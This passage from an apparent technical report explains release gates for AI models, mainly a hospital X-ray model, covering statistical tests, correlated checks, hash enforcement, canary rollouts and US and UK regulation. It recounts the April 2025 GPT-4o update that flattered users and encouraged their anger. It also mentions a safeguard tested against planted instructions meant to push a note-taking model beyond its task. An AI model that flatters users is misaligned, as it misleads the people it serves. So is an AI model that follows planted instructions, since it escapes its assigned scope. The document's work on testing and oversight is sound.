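The test could hardly have accepted any candidate, because the certification data held only 35 to 37 images of each digit. With 36 images, the margin of error in the Hoeffding test is 0.41. A candidate would have had to beat the incumbent's accuracy by 0.38 on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. In five of the ten attempts, the new models came from a series that was slightly more accurate on average than the incumbents. The refusals are therefore not evidence of the candidates' quality, and a team could have predicted them before training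 any models.

The paired approximation would not have made the test precise enough, because with 6% disagreement and 36 images its margin of error is still 0.07. It can also pass a candidate on too little evidence. If two models happen to agree on all 36 images, the estimated standard error is zero and the candidate passes, even though, by the calculation behind the rule of three, 36 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 8%. A gate that uses the approximation should require a minimum number of cases where the models disagree, or switch to an exact test when there are few.

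Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had ample data for their test in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used the records of about 45,600 women at two London centres to compare the usual two human readers with one human reader and an AI system. In both arms, a pair of readers settled the cases that each centre normally sends for a joint decision. The researchers set the tolerance in advance at five percentage points.

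In all, 723 women had cancer, counting cancers that appeared in the following three years or so. Sensitivity was 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with the AI system, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.7 to +3.2 percentage points. The AI arm passed easily overall and also passed at each centre. The width of the interval implies that the two arms disagreed on about 7% of the cancers, close to the 6% in the X-ray example.

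Most of the subgroups had too few cases, with 25 of the 29 containing fewer than 300 women with cancer. The subgroup for Siemens X-ray machines had only 35, and its sensitivity changed by −5.7 points, with an interval from −14.3 to 0. That could be a serious problem with one make of machine or just chance. A gate that required every subgroup to pass would have blocked the system, while one that required only the overall result to pass would have released it without settling which it was.

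### Labelling only the disagreements

Collecting X-rays costs much less than paying radiologists to label them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the labelling cost by running both models on unlabelled data first. Cases where the models give the same answer don't need labels, because the correct answer can't change the difference between their scores.

The method sometimes needs no labels, because two models that disagree on 0.5% of cases can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the tests on harmless updates, mostly routine changes such as retraining with a different random seed, needed no labels. Where the models disagreed more often, the method labelled a random sample of the disagreements and needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

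The saving is smaller for sensitivity than for accuracy. If 10% of X-rays are urgent, two models that disagree on 1% of all X-rays could still differ by 0.10 in sensitivity, because all the disagreements might fall on urgent cases. To pass the candidate without labels, the group would need a disagreement rate below 0.3% of all X-rays. Otherwise, radiologists must label a sample of the disagreements, and the group must also estimate the total number of urgent cases to calculate sensitivity.

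The method works only if the score depends solely on the model's answer and the correct one. It works for the X-ray flags, but not for a booking agent's emails if another model grades their quality. It also assumes that the data stay stable during the test. When Balachandran added sudden bursts of changed data, the 95% intervals missed the true average difference in about 16% of runs. Starting a new interval every 2,000 cases reduced this to 6.5%.

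## Combining the results into a decision and enforcing a block

After testing, the hospital group has dozens of results for each model: sensitivity and specificity at four hospitals, scores at every level of blur and noise, and the outcome of the attacks. It has to combine these into one decision and make sure a blocked model can't reach patients.

### Requirements that can each block a release

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted average, but an average lets a gain in one score offset a failure in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.06 in specificity would cancel a loss of 0.06 in sensitivity, even though the model would miss more collapsed lungs. This is why failing any one limit in the group's profile is enough to block the candidate.

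*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed a gate of this kind through 38 test runs of an application built on a language model. The gate scored five qualities, including task success, response time and safety. In the first two runs the application scored 100% on task success but only 50% on evidence, and the gate returned a rollback decision both times. Ordinary software checks alone would have passed all 38 runs.

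### Several imperfect tests of one property

Other tests measure the same thing repeatedly. The group might write 12 tests of whether the booking agent keeps patients' records private, each of which sometimes gives the wrong result. If no single test is a requirement in its own right, the group can choose how many of the 12 the agent must pass. Pollanen calculates what that choice costs, using two quantities:

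- q, the false-clearance rate: the chance that a flawed candidate gets through the gate.
- σ, the share of good candidates that the gate keeps.

The main example uses the error rates given earlier: a flawed candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time. The candidates are the many intermediate versions that a training run produces, of which 1,000 are flawed and only 10 are good. The reliability of the gate is the share of released candidates that are good:

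reliability = 10σ ÷ (10σ + 1,000q)

If the tests err independently and a candidate must pass all eight, a good candidate passes with probability σ = 0.95⁸ = 0.66 and a flawed one with probability q = 0.3⁸ = 0.000066. On average, 6.6 good candidates and 0.07 flawed ones get through, so the reliability is 99%. With seven tests it is 97%. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the mix of candidates. If good and flawed candidates were equally common, four tests would give 99%.

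Real tests rarely err independently. If all 12 privacy tests ask for records in English, an agent that leaks them only in Turkish will pass every one. Pollanen represents this by giving each candidate a hidden score on each test:

score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

A candidate passes a test if its score is above a cut-off. θ is the same for all of a candidate's tests, while ε is fresh random noise on each test, so ρ is the correlation between the scores. If a flawed candidate has a high θ, every test in the set is more likely to miss its flaw. The table shows the effect of correlation when a candidate must pass every test.

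| Correlation ρ | Tests needed for 99% reliability | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on real release gates. In the model, adding tests under the pass-everything rule always raises reliability and always rejects more good candidates. Correlation between tests also rules out a more lenient rule. With 20 independent tests, 15 passes are enough for 99% reliability, but at a correlation of 0.3, even 20 passes out of 20 give only 86%.

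A wrong guess about the correlation can matter more than the choice of pass mark. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 candidates, 10 of them good, and requires 12 passes out of 12. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, the gate is 94% reliable and releases 0.4 flawed candidates on average. If the correlation is 0.4, the gate is 62% reliable and releases 4.3 flawed candidates on average.

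Measuring the correlation is hard because it requires candidates already known to be good or flawed, and the two groups must be analysed separately. In a mixed group, scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together because some models are better at everything. A team can certify its gate directly from labelled candidates, without a statistical model, but one of Pollanen's examples requires about 221,000 flawed ones. A hospital group that releases a few models a year will never have that many. It would do better to replace some of its 12 similar privacy tests with different kinds of test, such as an attack by a human expert or a check of which records the agent opened.

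### Four outcomes instead of two

A gate that can only pass or block has no good answer when a test didn't run. Zeloni and colleagues' gate for document-answering systems has four outcomes, which it assigns to each test case:

| Outcome | When the gate assigns it |
|---|---|
| Not evaluable | The case has no results at all |
| Block | The case fails a check that the profile sets to "block", or one on a fixed critical list, such as a leak of personal data |
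| Manual review | The case fails any other check, except those that the profile only observes |
| Promote | None of the above applies |

One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case is blocked but some are not evaluable, the version goes to a human reviewer. The gate promotes a version only when it promotes every case. The critical list takes precedence over the profile, so a check for leaked data still blocks even if somebody has set it to "observe" by mistake.

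Missing evidence must never count as a pass, because the missing cases are often the hard ones, like the large X-rays that made the sandbox run out of memory. Otherwise, a team under pressure could also improve its score by skipping the tests it expected the model to fail.

Invalid results, such as a 7 from an automated grader that scores from 0 to 1, need the same care. Rounding the 7 down to 1 would record a fault as a perfect score, and replacing it with 0 would record it as a terrible answer. Zeloni and colleagues' gate instead marks the check as failed and sends the case to a reviewer.

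Under this scheme, a case is "not evaluable" only if it has no results at all, so the gate relies on every check to report its own failure. If one check crashed without leaving a record, a case that passed the others could still be promoted. The hospital group should therefore compare its log with a list of expected results, not only with the list of X-rays.

### Checking an AI judge

Many teams have a language model grade answers when there are too many for people to read. Zeloni and colleagues tested two such judges on 1,200 answers from RAGBench, a public benchmark, to see if they could recognise answers that the source documents didn't support. The cheaper judge, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUC of 0.603, and gpt-4o had 0.783, where guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark's labels came from language models that its makers had calibrated against people, so these figures partly measure agreement with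 other models.

Both judges are old, and current ones may well do better. The more lasting finding is that the cheap judge's unreliability showed only when its scores were compared with reference labels. Every score it returned was valid, and its explanations were plausible throughout. The better judge's AUC ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on a question set called ExpertQA, so a judge that works well for one client may be nearly useless for another.

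Zeloni and colleagues require a new comparison with human labels in every field where a judge will influence decisions. Two people label the answers independently. Thirty answers are enough for a rough check, but a check that can support decisions needs 100. Even with 100 answers, half supported and half unsupported, an AUC of 0.78 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Until a judge meets the profile's standard, it can send cases to review but can't block them, and changing the underlying model cancels the judge's approval.

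### Making the block hold

A decision in a report doesn't stop anybody from copying a file to a server. The hospital group can connect the decision to the file with a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does:

1. Before testing, the sandbox controller calculates the candidate's hash and stores it with the results.
2. If the candidate passes, the release controller adds the hash to the list of approved versions in the registry, the store from which the hospitals' servers fetch their models.
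3. Before a server loads a model, it calculates the hash again and refuses any file that is not on the list.
4. If the candidate fails, nobody adds anything to the list and the servers keep running the incumbent.

With this design, a model stays blocked unless someone acts. The developers should not have permission to edit the list, in line with Jarmak's separation of the power to propose a model from the power to release it.

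The same check also applies to the test itself. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, a separate examining program runs each candidate and marks the result invalid if the candidate's hash doesn't match the declared one. Without this check, a team could test one file and release another, most likely by accident.

Checking a hash is quick. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports 0.03 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the same as the one on record, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash will pass the check. A secret key can protect the record, but anyone who holds the key can forge one, and an attacker can still restore an old file with its genuine record. The group should therefore keep the list on a separate system and delete versions it has withdrawn.

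The same file can also behave differently after a software update. Modelstamp records the versions of Python and the packages that matter to the model, and compares them with the current versions before loading it. For the X-ray model, the approved record should also cover the image-preparation program and the cut-off for a flag, since the group tested all of these together.

Some gates enforce less than they seem to. One gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* accepted any candidate with a net gain on its development set. It calculated whether each gain was statistically significant but didn't require significance, and it accepted three of twelve candidates whose gains were not significant. Jarmak's tool CodeProbe blocks a release until the two latest full test runs have passed, but those runs can involve different versions of the software, so the version about to be released may not have passed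 twice.

The gate needs an official override for emergencies. For example, a new scanner might produce images that the current model can't read, in which case a flawed candidate could be better than nothing. Without an official override, engineers under pressure will find an unofficial way around the gate. The group can let one named person outside the development team approve overrides. The registry records that person's name, the failed requirement, the reason and an expiry date, and marks the version as "overridden", not "passed". If overrides become common, either the thresholds are wrong or the gate no longer blocks releases effectively. An internal override can't replace a regulator's approval where the law requires it.

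### Shadow runs, canary releases and rollback

A candidate that passes in the sandbox can still fail in live use because of the software around it. *Harbormaster* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that flags suspicious ship movements, where every new model has to pass a test on held-out data, then a shadow run, then a canary release.

In the shadow run, the old model and the candidate score the same inputs, and the candidate passes if the average absolute difference between their scores does not exceed a preset limit. Sharma tested this on a candidate with a deliberate bug in the part that prepares live data. The candidate had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the held-out data, which never passed through the faulty part. In the shadow run, the average difference was 0.61, above the limit of 0.05, so the gate rejected the candidate. The inputs were synthetic, and the test took its correct answers from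 the scores being tested, so the perfect AUC was guaranteed. The test shows that a shadow run can catch this kind of fault, but not how common such faults are.

A limit on the average difference is a crude test because it measures change rather than error. It would block a candidate that corrected many of the incumbent's mistakes, and it could miss a serious fault. Suppose a new X-ray model lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 on 1% of X-rays and leaves the rest unchanged. The average difference is 0.008, far below the limit of 0.05. But if 10% of X-rays are urgent and all the changed ones are among them, the new model misses a tenth of the urgent cases. The hospital group's radiologists eventually read every X-ray, so a better test is to wait for their readings and check which model was right whenever the two disagreed.

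Nobody acts on the candidate's flags during a shadow run, so the run can't show how people will respond to them. A canary release can. Sharma's system gives the candidate 5% of the traffic, then 25%, 50% and 100%. At each step it calculates a burn rate:

burn rate = share of requests that fail ÷ share allowed to fail

If the target is 99.9% success, 0.1% of requests may fail, so a failure rate of 1.5% is 15 times the allowed rate, or a burn rate of 15. A burn rate above 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes returns all traffic to the old model. A slower alarm uses a lower limit over six hours. In a second drill, the system did switch back when a planted fault appeared at the 25% step. The drill triggered the alarm artificially, so it did not test whether the system would detect the fault.

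A canary release can reveal crashes and delays within minutes, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy. If one hospital sends 5% of its X-rays to the candidate model, about seven a week will be urgent. A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 would miss 0.7 of these on average and one with 0.84 would miss 1.1, a difference that would take many months to detect. The group therefore has to measure sensitivity beforehand, on archived images and in the shadow run, where both models score every case.

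Rollback is fastest if the old model stays deployed alongside the new one. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates software that blocks attacks on language models. Engineers never alter a version in use. They install the new one beside it, run it in shadow mode and then move customers over gradually, a process that takes days to weeks. The release decision depends on changes in the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all inputs flagged, which is useful because it can be measured without labels.

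Going back to the old model doesn't undo what the new one did. If the booking agent has cancelled 40 appointments, they stay cancelled until somebody restores them, so the group also needs a record of every action each version took.

These safeguards can worsen overall results. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a two-stage canary on 13 data streams in which models had to be retrained as conditions changed. When each retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the rollback, gave better overall results on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because the canary delayed useful updates. Their measure counts every wrong prediction equally, so it gives no extra weight to the rare disastrous release that a canary is meant to stop, which a hospital would weigh much more heavily.

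### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A model can pass every formal check and still be a mistake to release, as OpenAI found with one update to ChatGPT. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

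OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version's results on offline test sets generally looked good, and that the small number of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because of the users' positive response, a decision it now calls wrong.

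A rule about missing evidence would not have helped, because it catches tests that didn't run, and nobody had written the relevant test. The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests judged the update by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training signals. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained to please them would tend to do well on a test that measures how much they like its answers. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors in Pollanen's model.

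By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Before the incident, its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and didn't directly block a launch. The company now says that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can all block one. It has committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI's account was written too early to show whether it kept these promises.

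The hospital group could copy the most important change by giving its radiologists a formal vote. If two of them say the candidate's flags look odd, the outcome becomes "manual review", regardless of the sensitivity figures.

### Repeated releases

A gate that works for one release can fail over twenty, for two separate reasons.

Certification data become less reliable as they are reused. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and kept making similar changes whenever one passed. Each test was run at a 10% error rate, but the gate approved at least one harmful change in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that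 the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

Hiding the scores is not enough, because even a pass or a fail reveals some information. The developer's next proposal depends on the results so far, so three rounds of testing can lead to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different tests, and 15 rounds to 32,767. Dividing the permitted error equally among all of them is safe but makes each test extremely strict. Better procedures pass an approved change's share of the permitted error on to later tests and account for how similar successive versions are. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, where most changes were improvements, the best such procedure approved 5.5 changes on average, compared with two under equal division. The final model had an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75.

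Replacing the test set solves the problem of reuse but makes old and new scores hard to compare. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, the success rate fell significantly over the 38 runs, mainly because the test set had grown from 59 to 133 scenarios and become harder. Jarmak recommends running both test sets for a while and keeping the old model able to run. If the old model's score changes on a rerun, the fault is in the test, not the candidate.

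New cases that come mainly from the incumbent's failures make any other model look better, as do attacks collected from the incumbent. *The Frontier Must Grow* used an exam of 889 questions that the original model had failed in four attempts. Under the final test settings, that model answered 12 of them correctly, and the first round of retrained models answered 92 to 131. On a fresh exam, the same round raised the average score only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

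The other reason is bio-creep, the build-up of small accepted losses. In the 2019 simulation of alternating updates by Feng and colleagues, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 when the gate compared each update with just the last approved version, but only to 0.778 when it compared each update with all earlier approved versions. The stricter policy adopted good updates more slowly in a simulation where every new model was much better than the last. Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without such delays, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

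Controlling the error rate doesn't by itself prevent bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a gate for AI systems that repeatedly update themselves. The gate collects evidence case by case and accepts a candidate as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α (20 for α = 0.05), where α is that candidate's share of an overall error budget. If the evidence never reaches that threshold, the incumbent stays. But *TAME* (2026) points out that each accepted update can still perform worse than its predecessor by as much as the tolerance.

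The group therefore needs to limit the total loss as well as the errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference, much as the group does with its floor of 0.85, or keeping a running budget of tolerated losses, but they tested neither. With a total budget of 0.04, a release that lost 0.02 would leave 0.02 for all later ones. Limiting the errors takes more data. To hold the total chance of a false release to 5% over five releases, the group could test each at the 1% level, which takes about 1,050 urgent X-rays per hospital, the same number as testing five candidates on the same data.

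### The decision on the X-ray candidate

The group's latest candidate has met every limit for specificity, blur and noise. For sensitivity, each hospital supplied 1,000 urgent X-rays, with these invented results:

| Hospital | Incumbent | Candidate | Change (95% confidence interval) | Within the 0.03 tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.930 | +0.030 (+0.014 to +0.046) | Yes |
| B | 0.900 | 0.924 | +0.024 (+0.008 to +0.040) | Yes |
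| C | 0.900 | 0.918 | +0.018 (+0.002 to +0.034) | Yes |
| D | 0.900 | 0.860 | −0.040 (−0.058 to −0.022) | No |
| All four | 0.900 | 0.908 | +0.008 (0.000 to +0.016) | Not a requirement |

Overall, the candidate misses 368 urgent cases, compared with 400 for the incumbent. At hospital D, it finds 22 cases that the incumbent missed but misses 62 that the incumbent found, so the number of missed cases there rises from 100 to 140. Most of the confidence interval for hospital D lies below −0.03, so the candidate fails the non-inferiority test there. It also fails the floor, because the interval for its own sensitivity has a lower bound of 0.84. The gate blocks the candidate, so its hash never enters the registry and all four hospitals keep the incumbent.

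The profile describes a single release for all four hospitals, so it doesn't cover releasing the candidate at hospitals A, B and C only, which somebody will probably propose. Separate releases could be a sensible policy, and the group can write them into the next version of the profile. If it adopted them now, it would be changing the rule because of the results, and four separate decisions would give a bad candidate four chances to pass. An override would be hard to justify, because the incumbent still works.

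The developers ask to see the 62 X-rays and find that most came from portable machines. They now know what to fix, but looking at the X-rays has turned hospital D's certification images into development data. The repaired candidate needs new certification images from every hospital, and at 140 urgent cases a week, collecting another 1,000 takes a little over seven weeks.

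## Release gates for medical AI

The hospital group uses its release gate to decide which version of the X-ray model its patients get. A company that sells the model also needs a regulator's permission, and may need to ask again after a significant change. That is awkward if developers retrain the model several times a year. The United States lets companies get planned changes authorised in advance. Britain has used a regulatory sandbox to find out what its rules should be.

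### The US change control plan

A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to set out how it intends to change a device, how it will test each change and what results it must get. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission to release an update that follows the plan. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

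The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The guidance is not binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The exemption, however, comes from a statute, and an authorised plan becomes part of the device's marketing authorisation. A company can therefore depart from the guidance when it writes its plan, but it must follow the authorised plan to keep the exemption.

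The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), on the December 2024 version of the guidance, covers the three parts of a plan. The first part describes the modifications. The FDA recommends a small number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. For example, the company might retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another source, or improve results for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The description also states whether updates install automatically and whether every site gets the same version.

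The modification protocol then gives the method for each change, in four areas. The examples here are invented for the X-ray model.

| Area | X-ray example |
|---|---|
| Data management | Collect new images from all four hospitals, and split them by patient |
| Retraining | Keep the model's design, and retrain it on the old and new images together |
| Performance evaluation | Allow a loss of sensitivity of at most 0.03 at each hospital |
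| Update procedures | Start with a shadow run, tell the radiologists, and keep the old version ready |

The FDA also recommends a table that links every planned change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it, so that a reviewer can spot a change with no test.

Finally, the impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares every modified version with the original device, which helps to limit bio-creep. Similarly, a competitor seeking clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan.

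### When an update passes, fails or falls outside the plan

One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and is sold with an imaging drug. The plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a preset level. The FDA describes two updates to this system. The third, in the middle row of the table, is invented, but its consequence comes from the FDA's flowchart.

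| Update | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining according to the protocol | Processing is 20% faster, and accuracy is statistically equivalent to the baseline | The manufacturer releases the update and records the change and its analysis |
| The same retraining | Processing is 20% faster, but sensitivity falls below the preset level | The plan no longer covers the update, which will probably need a new submission |
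| A version for a different dose of the drug | The plan does not include this change | The manufacturer must make a new submission before selling it |

A manufacturer may therefore still be able to release an update that fails a criterion, but it has to apply the ordinary rules instead of using the shortcut. The FDA explains those rules in another non-binding document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*. A 510(k) is the usual US application for a device that resembles one already on sale.

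The example doesn't give the preset level or the number of images, and it doesn't define "statistically equivalent". The definition would matter in a real plan, because if the term meant only that a test found no significant difference, it would have the same weakness as the no-detected-harm rule. Another FDA example, about software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable, avoids this problem. According to StarFish Medical, a consultancy, the plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a preset non-inferiority margin.

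### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, where companies work with the regulator on how to test products that the current rules handle badly. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 applied for the pilot and four completed it. Some testing took place in workshops, where experts worked through scenarios, and some on computers away from patients. The hospital tests were shadow runs.

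The four pilot projects studied different problems:

- Philips used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports. Having another language model grade them raised the risk that the two would share the same errors.
- AutoMedica asked its clinical question-answering tool 436 questions. The tool, which looks up official guidelines before answering, invented nothing, while a baseline model produced 23 hallucinations.
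- OncoFlow tried several ways of explaining a model's output to clinicians, patients and regulators.
- Newton's Tree monitored AI use at two hospitals, reviewing 180 reports, and found that staff at one of them relied on the AI too much.

By the rule of three, AutoMedica's result is compatible with hallucinations in up to 0.7% of answers, even if the questions count as independent trials.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. The table summarises the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

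| Product | Use | Testing | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | Workshop, simulated and real consultations | A safeguard that worked in simulation made no clear difference in practice |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital notes | Workshop and synthetic notes | A newer model was better in some ways and worse in another |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides | Workshop and a comparison of two versions | The rules don't make clear when an improvement needs a new review |
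| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides | Workshop | Agreement with pathologists is a poor measure if the AI sees more than they do |
| DeepX AI | Triages skin lesions | Workshop | Removing a clinician's check can change the risk without changing the model |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | Workshop | With so few patients, it is hard to set reliable alarms |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Supports weight loss | Workshop | Features that are harmless alone can together amount to a medical device |

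TORTUS produced the clearest comparison between the sandbox and real use, reported in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company tested two safeguards, one that removes statements the consultation doesn't support and another that blocks instructions that would push the model beyond note-taking. With the first safeguard, the share of text chunks with unsupported content that could influence care fell from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. The second worked against the planted instructions in the simulation but had no significant effect in real use, probably because clinicians rarely try to manipulate their own note-taking software. It may still be worth having in case someone does.

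Small error rates per chunk add up over a whole note. The MHRA reports possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without the safeguards and 20% with them. If errors were independent, per-chunk rates of 2.9% and 1.3% would give almost exactly those figures for notes of 17 chunks (1 − 0.971¹⁷ and 1 − 0.987¹⁷). A clinician might check notes much more carefully after reading that one in five may contain out-of-scope content than after reading only the 1.3% rate.

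### A model swap that missed its own criteria

NHS England's summariser depends on a language model from an outside supplier, which may withdraw it. The team therefore wrote a change plan and tested it by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team wanted no measure to become significantly worse and expected significant gains in completeness and groundedness (how well the source notes support the summary).

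The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise, but the swap missed two of the written criteria. Readability scores fell, and groundedness didn't improve significantly. The groundedness criterion may have been impossible to meet, since groundedness stayed at its maximum of 1.0 when the team ran one set of notes through the system 500 times.

NHS England concluded that automated scores can detect a change but people have to decide what it means. That is sensible in an experiment, especially since another language model assigned the scores and nobody had yet calibrated it against human judgement. But in a working change plan, waiving a failed criterion after seeing the results would be an override. Under the FDA's flowchart, the swap would have fallen outside the plan.

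The team also tested whether its monitoring would detect a new disease by adding an invented one halfway through four weeks of synthetic notes. The scores didn't change. The summariser inferred enough from the surrounding text to perform as before, and the disease was also unfamiliar to the grading model, so it didn't mark the summaries down. The completeness score fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes. The team now considers input monitoring and quick user feedback more effective for detecting new diseases.

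### Whether the Airlock can stop a product

The Airlock is not a release gate. Its reports set no pass mark that a product must reach before it goes on sale, and TORTUS was already in use when it joined. The companies ran the tests and wrote the case studies, while the MHRA advised on the methods. In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the MHRA calls the tests a snapshot of the wider validation that companies carry out. A poor result could persuade a company to fix its product, but it mainly shows the regulator where the rules need work.

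During the reporting period for the Airlock's second phase, the government published draft regulations that include change control plans. They apply only to products that must be checked by an approved body, an organisation that assesses devices for the UK market. This excludes general laboratory tests such as PANProfiler and the lowest-risk class of device, in which TORTUS is registered and NHS England intends to register its summariser. The Airlock tested only these three products beyond workshops, so the draft regulations don't cover any of the products with the most test evidence.

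The Airlock's findings also went to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which reported in September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and gets fuller permission if its results justify it. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government had not formally responded when the report came out.

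### Missing validation and recalls

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,247 entries in late August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). It is much harder to find out how many of them have change control plans. An interviewee in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* complained that public information about these devices was limited. One device known to have a plan is Apple's software for detecting irregular heart rhythms. Its public summary mentions a list defining "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms and a protocol for testing them.

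There is more evidence about the original clearances. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people. According to the paper, many therefore arrive with little or no clinical evaluation, though it doesn't give a share for the full 950.

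Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 separate events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events, and 79 of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At those odds, a device that otherwise had a 4% chance of recall would have a chance of about 10%.

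The comparison takes account of the type of manufacturer, the clearance period and the medical specialty, but other differences could explain part of the result:

- A widely used device gives people more chances to discover a fault.
- Some recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have nothing to do with the AI.
- A company that monitors its products well may recall more of them.
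- "No reported validation" means that the FDA's public summary didn't mention any, and the company may have done some anyway.

The type of manufacturer was even more strongly associated with recalls than missing validation was. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch early. These companies may also sell more units of each device, which the analysis didn't adjust for.

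A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference, although Ren, Fraser and colleagues conclude in the abstract that missing information is associated with recalls. Their statistical model also pulls weak effects towards zero, which may partly explain the lower estimate.

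Together, the studies make it plausible that clinical validation prevents some recalls, but they can't show how many. They also can't show whether change control plans are safe, because neither compares updates released under a plan with updates that went through a new review.

### Faster updates or closer review

Candidates and workshop participants in the Airlock widely supported change plans. Many of them develop AI products and would benefit from faster updates, but their argument doesn't depend on that. A model that stays the same can become less safe as patients and equipment change. If a skin-lesion tool turns out to work badly on darker skin, patients keep getting the worse version while the fix is under review. And when a supplier withdraws a language model, a company whose product uses it can't keep the version that the regulator reviewed.

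One argument for closer review is that, under a plan, the regulator approves the test before anyone knows the result, and the company then judges its own results. Fixing the criteria in advance removes the temptation to adjust them to fit the result, but weak criteria still let through false improvements, as the simple rule did in BRIDGE's clinical tasks. NHS England also warns that many small changes can add up to a device very different from the one the regulator first assessed. The FDA's comparison with the original version helps with this, but only for the qualities someone chose to measure.

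The recall studies are indirectly relevant to this dispute. If the first review misses faults that appear within a year, a change plan authorised in that review could have the same gaps. Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective evaluation, or making clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data. They propose this for devices in general and don't discuss change plans.

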